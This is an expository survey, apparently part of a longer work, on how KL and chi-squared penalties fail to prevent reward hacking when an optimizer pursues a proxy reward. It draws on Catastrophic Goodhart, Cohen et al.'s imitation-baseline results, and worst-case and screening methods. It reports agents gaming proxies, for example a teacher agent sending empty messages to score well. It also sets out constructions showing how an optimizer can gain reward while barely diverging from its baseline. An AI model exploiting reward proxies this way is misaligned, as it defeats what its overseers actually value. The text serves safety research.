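KL divergence depends on how likely each output is, but not on how highly the proxy scores it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how an optimizer can exploit this. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its large values become rare only slowly, or more precisely if

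e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every a > 0

Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution, by contrast, has light tails.

By their Theorem 1, if scores have a heavy tail under the baseline, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is another distribution with an average score above M and a KL divergence from the baseline below ε. They construct it as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
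2. Raise the combined probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another.
3. Scale down the probability of everything else to compensate.

The favored outputs score at least t, so they contribute at least c/t × t = c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) ). With a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, but the gain remains.

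The table compares a heavy tail, P(X > x) = 1/x³, with a light one, P(X > x) = e^(−x), for c = 10. The average score rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

A language model can carry out this construction by changing the probability of each complete answer according to its score. If the true value V has a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in V's average, so the proxy score can grow without limit while V ends up no higher than under the baseline.

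If an omitted value has range 1, a KL divergence of 0.0024 between complete outputs keeps the total variation, and therefore the loss, below 0.035. But harm can also have a heavy tail, and then the same construction, applied to the size of the harm, gives a distribution with arbitrarily small KL divergence and arbitrarily large expected harm. Optimization would favor those harmful outputs if the proxy scored them highly.

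Kwa and colleagues point out that comparing occupancy measures doesn't help if the divergence is still KL. Capping the probability ratio, as a quantilizer does, helps because the construction relies on large ratios, making the favored outputs 10 million times as likely at t = 1,000. Limiting chi-squared divergence also helps as long as the variance is finite. The heavy tail in the table has a standard deviation of 0.87, so by the earlier bound a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. With a tail of 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite, and chi-squared divergence shrinks to zero just as KL does.

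Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the models' errors are light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

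Light tails are enough for a good outcome if the error is also independent of the true value. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's baseline probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). With independence, the second factor has no effect on the average of V. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, the average of V rises by 1/β, so a weaker penalty gives a better result. (The tails must be thinner than any exponential. Otherwise the weights have no finite total once β is small, and no best policy exists.)

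Independence is the weaker assumption. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing too hard against small reward models lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality. Suppose that quality is normal with variance 1, and that the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and none elsewhere. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with lucky errors, so the average quality of the top scorers levels off at 1, however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better middling outputs need less luck.)

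A designer can remove a heavy tail by clipping the reward. But clipping a stock-trading agent's profits and losses removes its incentive to keep large losses from becoming enormous, so the reward now omits something else the designer values.

### When the baseline is a learned imitation

In language-model training, the baseline is usually a model that predicts what people would write, not the people themselves. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to this model and still behave differently from the people it predicts.

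Suppose a gardener never crosses the flower bed. A model trained on a limited record of the gardener's walks can't rule out crossing and gives it a probability of 0.001. The gardener's KL divergence from the model is only 0.001, so the model scores very well on the usual training objective. A robot that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the gardener.

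The problem gets worse when the robot looks for such gaps. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person, and any event that has never happened before.
2. Form a second hypothesis, on which the person acts the same way until the event and then pursues the proxy as effectively as possible. This takes a program that is longer by some number of bits, Δ.
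3. Since the event has never happened, both hypotheses have predicted all the data equally well. The data therefore can't reduce the weight of the second relative to the first.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives a weight of at least about 2^(−Δ) to a sudden switch to pursuing the proxy. An agent that makes the switch incurs a KL divergence of at most about 0.69Δ in total, however long it goes on acting.

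If the event and the goal take 20 extra bits to describe, a lifetime KL budget of 14 is enough to allow high proxy reward. More training data barely helps, because it only makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows that a KL limit has to be fairly tight to prevent high proxy reward where it is harmful, but it doesn't show that high proxy reward is harmful.

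No computer can run the ideal imitator, so they also tested a real language model. The agent played a teacher, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's baseline. Another model scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1. Instead of the usual penalty, they set a hard cap of 10 or 20 on the KL divergence over the whole 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, each of which scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line breaks to fit in more empty replies. It used most of its budget on the first few turns, because once the messages were empty, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the baseline's conversations over this agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and over the budget-10 agents' in 84.7%.

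With a KL budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the baseline does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably diverged more from real teachers than from Mixtral. They also found that silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. The total divergence over a run is therefore more useful to monitor than the divergence per token.

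The experiment covers only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but it earned a high reward because of a quirk in this scoring rule, so the result doesn't show that high-reward strategies are simple in general. Other rewards also encourage changes at a few tokens, which incur little KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. A KL penalty favors changing only the final answer, because changing the reasoning is penalized at many more tokens.

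Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps the hypotheses that remain reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose the gardener's chance of crossing an unfamiliar bed is 0, 0.001 and 0.02 under three such hypotheses. The pessimistic imitator then crosses the bed with probability 0, takes the corridor with probability 0.98, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.02.

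The pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, provided the true description of the person is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person. This restores the main advantage of a behavior limit, which is that it keeps the policy close to a person whose conduct reflects values nobody listed. The probability of asking for help also declines over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite.

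However, nobody has a practical version yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. An agent that stays this close to human behavior may also be less able to outperform people.

### States the baseline never visited

In principle, Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty keeps the agent out of states the baseline never visits, but how well it does so in practice depends on how well the discriminator is trained.

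In the traffic simulation, Liu and colleagues found that the loss of the original, undertrained discriminator stayed near 1.4. A network that gives every state-action pair even odds has about the same loss (2 log 2). More training brought the loss below 0.2. The agent's share of time in pairs that the baseline never visited then fell from 0.038% to 0.018% in traffic, and from 0.025% to 0.003% in the tomato gridworld. These small shares matter because the harm in those states has no known limit. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network found no unvisited pairs, possibly because it failed to recognize them.

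Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. Instead of trusting one proxy, their agent prepares for the worst true reward that has correlation r with it. The agent maximizes

g − ( √(1 − r²) / r ) · √( χ² − g² )

where g is the proxy gain in standard deviations. This is their sharper bound from the previous section, divided by r. Compared with the original penalty, the term under the root is smaller, since it leaves out the part of the departure that directly serves the proxy, but the weight is larger. At r = 0.3 it is 3.2 instead of 0.95, and at r = 0.9 it is 0.48 instead of 0.44.

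The next table gives returns in standard deviations of the reward under the baseline, so the baseline scores 0. "Worst case" is the return under the least favorable reward with the assumed correlation, excluding runs that enter unvisited pairs.

| Environment | Measure | Original penalty | Same, better discriminator | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Worst case | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
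| | True return | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | Worst case | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| | True return | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Glucose | Worst case | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| | True return | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Tomatoes | Worst case | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| | True return | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Chatbot | Worst case | −1.84 | not tested | −0.10 |
| | True return | 8.3 | not tested | 5.4 |

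Worst-case training improves the worst case in every environment, sometimes by a very large amount. But it can lower the true return when the true reward isn't the worst possible one, as it does relative to the original penalty in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot task. Better discriminator training also lowered the true return in traffic and tomatoes, although it turned a loss into a gain in the pandemic task.

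None of the worst-case scores is positive. An agent that copied the baseline would score 0 in each case, so training didn't come close to maximizing the objective, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these policies beats the baseline.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. This rules out strange rewards and shows which features the policy neglects. If the worst reward can include only the proxy's features, the variant's worst case is 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. If it can include the features of the true reward, such as commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, the worst case falls to −0.12 and −0.17. Like feature matching, the variant doesn't protect features left off the list.

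The designer must also choose r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Worst-case training achieved a higher true return than the baseline at five of those values in the tomato gridworld and at only two in traffic. They suggest starting with a moderate value if the designer can't estimate r.

### When no penalty weight works

Even with exact occupancy measures, there may be no weight that favors a good policy over both the baseline and a hacking policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, examines this in four gridworlds. In each, the researchers trained a safe baseline B, a hacking policy H that maximizes the proxy, and a good policy G that maximizes the true reward.

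Let J be a policy's proxy return and D its divergence from the baseline. With weight λ, a policy scores J − λD, and the baseline scores J_B. The good policy beats the baseline if

λ < (J_G − J_B) / D_G

and it beats the hacking policy if

λ · (D_H − D_G) > J_H − J_G

What the second condition requires depends on which policy is further from the baseline:

- If H is further away, λ must be greater than (J_H − J_G)/(D_H − D_G).
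- If both are equally far, G must have the higher proxy return, whatever λ is.
- If G is further away, λ must be less than (J_G − J_H)/(D_G − D_H), which is possible for a positive λ only if G has the higher proxy return.

The paper prints the first case with "less than" and leaves out the third. This is probably an error in the text, not in the calculation. With the printed inequality, any small enough weight would count as workable in the typical case, where hacking gets more reward and departs further from trusted behavior, and the paper would be unlikely to report so many failures.

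When hacking earns more proxy reward than the good policy does, the two conditions reduce to one:

(J_H − J_B) / D_H < (J_G − J_B) / D_G

A divergence penalty can rank the good policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking policy only if the good policy gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. Suppose the good policy gains 2 at a divergence of 1, and hacking gains 10 at a divergence of 6. Any penalty weight between 1.6 and 2 then ranks the good policy first. If hacking needs a divergence of only 4, no weight works, because it would have to be both above 2.67 and below 2.

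The table shows how often a workable weight existed across ten training runs. "Soft" policies choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. "Mostly greedy" policies choose the action with the highest estimated value, except for a 5% chance of acting at random.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
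| Soft | Root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy | Root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, worth 1 each, and avoid rocks, worth −1. Flipping a switch makes each rock worth 10 under the proxy reward. This makes hacking so rewarding that the penalty needed to discourage it also discourages collecting diamonds properly.

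The test ranks three fixed policies, but a real optimizer can choose others. It might find one that makes part of the honest improvement without hacking, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that the penalty is useless. A heavy enough penalty also prevents hacking, but it leaves the agent at the baseline.

The optimizer can also hack only occasionally, following the hacking policy in a fraction p of runs and the baseline in the rest. Its proxy gain and the square root of its chi-squared divergence from the baseline are then both p times their values under full hacking, so a large enough weight on a root-chi-squared penalty makes the penalty exceed the gain for every such mixture. KL divergence, however, shrinks roughly with p² when p is small. If the hacking policy goes only where the baseline also goes, the gain from some small amount of hacking will therefore exceed a KL penalty of any weight.

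Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the agent's experience instead of penalizing distance from trusted behavior. When the reward in a new observation differs from the agent's prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the observation and one without. It scores both using its current estimate of reward and keeps the observation only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well. In four gridworlds and three simulated-robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. If the current estimate is within ε of the true return for both copies, accepting an observation can lower the true return by at most 2ε relative to rejecting it.

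The method needs initial data free of hacking, and without such data its agent hacked the reward like an ordinary agent. Much of the method's success may come from that data, because freezing the early reward estimate did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The method works against a proxy that becomes misleading in new situations. But if the courtyard robot's reward never included the flowers, its early estimate doesn't include them either, and the screening would accept a shortcut across the flower bed.

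### How developers now use the KL penalty

Many developers who train language models to reason or use tools can check answers automatically, so they rely less on learned reward models. Those who keep a KL penalty mostly cite stable training as the reason.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better in mathematics. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers use KL regularization and stress stability because its runs can be very long. It also warns that a common estimate of KL becomes extremely noisy when the two policies are far apart, which is when a limit on departure would matter most.

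Others keep the penalty but move the baseline. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it because it helps models with earlier supervised training stay stable and produce varied outputs. The paper cites four others that argue for dropping the penalty because a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to reason, but it replies that this argument often applies to models without such training. As training continues, however, the penalty can dominate the objective and shrink the updates. The developers then replace the baseline with a recent version of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at regular intervals, to prevent a model that earns more reward for shorter answers from suddenly losing its ability to reason.

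A moving baseline, like repeated trust-region updates, limits how fast the model changes but not how far. *Scaling Up RL* resets the baseline just when it starts to hold the model back, which removes the restraint. This helps the measured reward, but at that point a fixed baseline would have begun to protect whatever the reward omits.

Experiments on whether the penalty improves the trained task give mixed results:

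- *SpatialThinker* (2025) trained a model to reason about space in images. A small KL penalty gave the best overall score, 73.7%, while a chi-squared penalty did worse than no penalty on several subtasks. Both penalties had the same weight, 0.01, and chi-squared is never smaller than KL, so the chi-squared penalty was the stricter one.
- *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports three comparisons of training with and without a KL term in the loss. The term improved every score in one, lowered every score in another and had mixed effects in the third. Subtracting KL from the reward instead made training collapse in all three.
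- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards derived from their own outputs, such as their confidence. A KL penalty delayed the eventual collapse but didn't prevent it.

### Does KL distance predict lost abilities?

A model's abilities outside its training task are a useful test case for omitted values, because the training reward leaves them out but researchers can measure them afterwards. The theory doesn't guarantee that the model will keep these abilities, because developers compute the KL divergence on the prompts used in training. A model trained on mathematics problems can stay close to the baseline on those problems and change in any way on questions about history.

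*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, strongly predicts how much a model forgets, across different training objectives and settings. It also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. The proposed explanation is that a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs, so it tends to find solutions close to the original model.

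*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but shows that this depends on the starting point. In simple simulations, supervised fine-tuning could forget less when the original distribution had a single peak, but reinforcement learning did better when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that forgetting under supervised fine-tuning depends on how similar the model is to the one that wrote the training answers. On one science benchmark, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

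A correlation across training methods doesn't show that adding a penalty preserves abilities. *APO* (2025) tests this more directly by training a model on visual reasoning with and without the penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and reached higher reasoning scores, but its reasoning later declined, and it did consistently worse on general benchmarks. The penalty thus protected abilities outside the training task but somewhat limited improvement on the task itself. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to resist false mathematical claims, uses a very weak penalty of 0.001 and therefore treats a separate test of general ability as essential.

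The usual KL penalty can also fail to protect a model's abilities. It discourages outputs that the original model rarely produced, but hardly discourages the new model from abandoning outputs that the original often produced. If the original model used two methods equally often and the new one uses only the first, the KL divergence is just 0.69. Swapping the two models in the formula makes it infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) observed this pattern when training continued past the point where a model performed best. The model settled on a few shortcuts and its performance fell. The penalized divergence showed little sign of the problem, while the reverse divergence rose much higher. A very strong penalty didn't solve the problem, because it discouraged useful changes as well as harmful ones.
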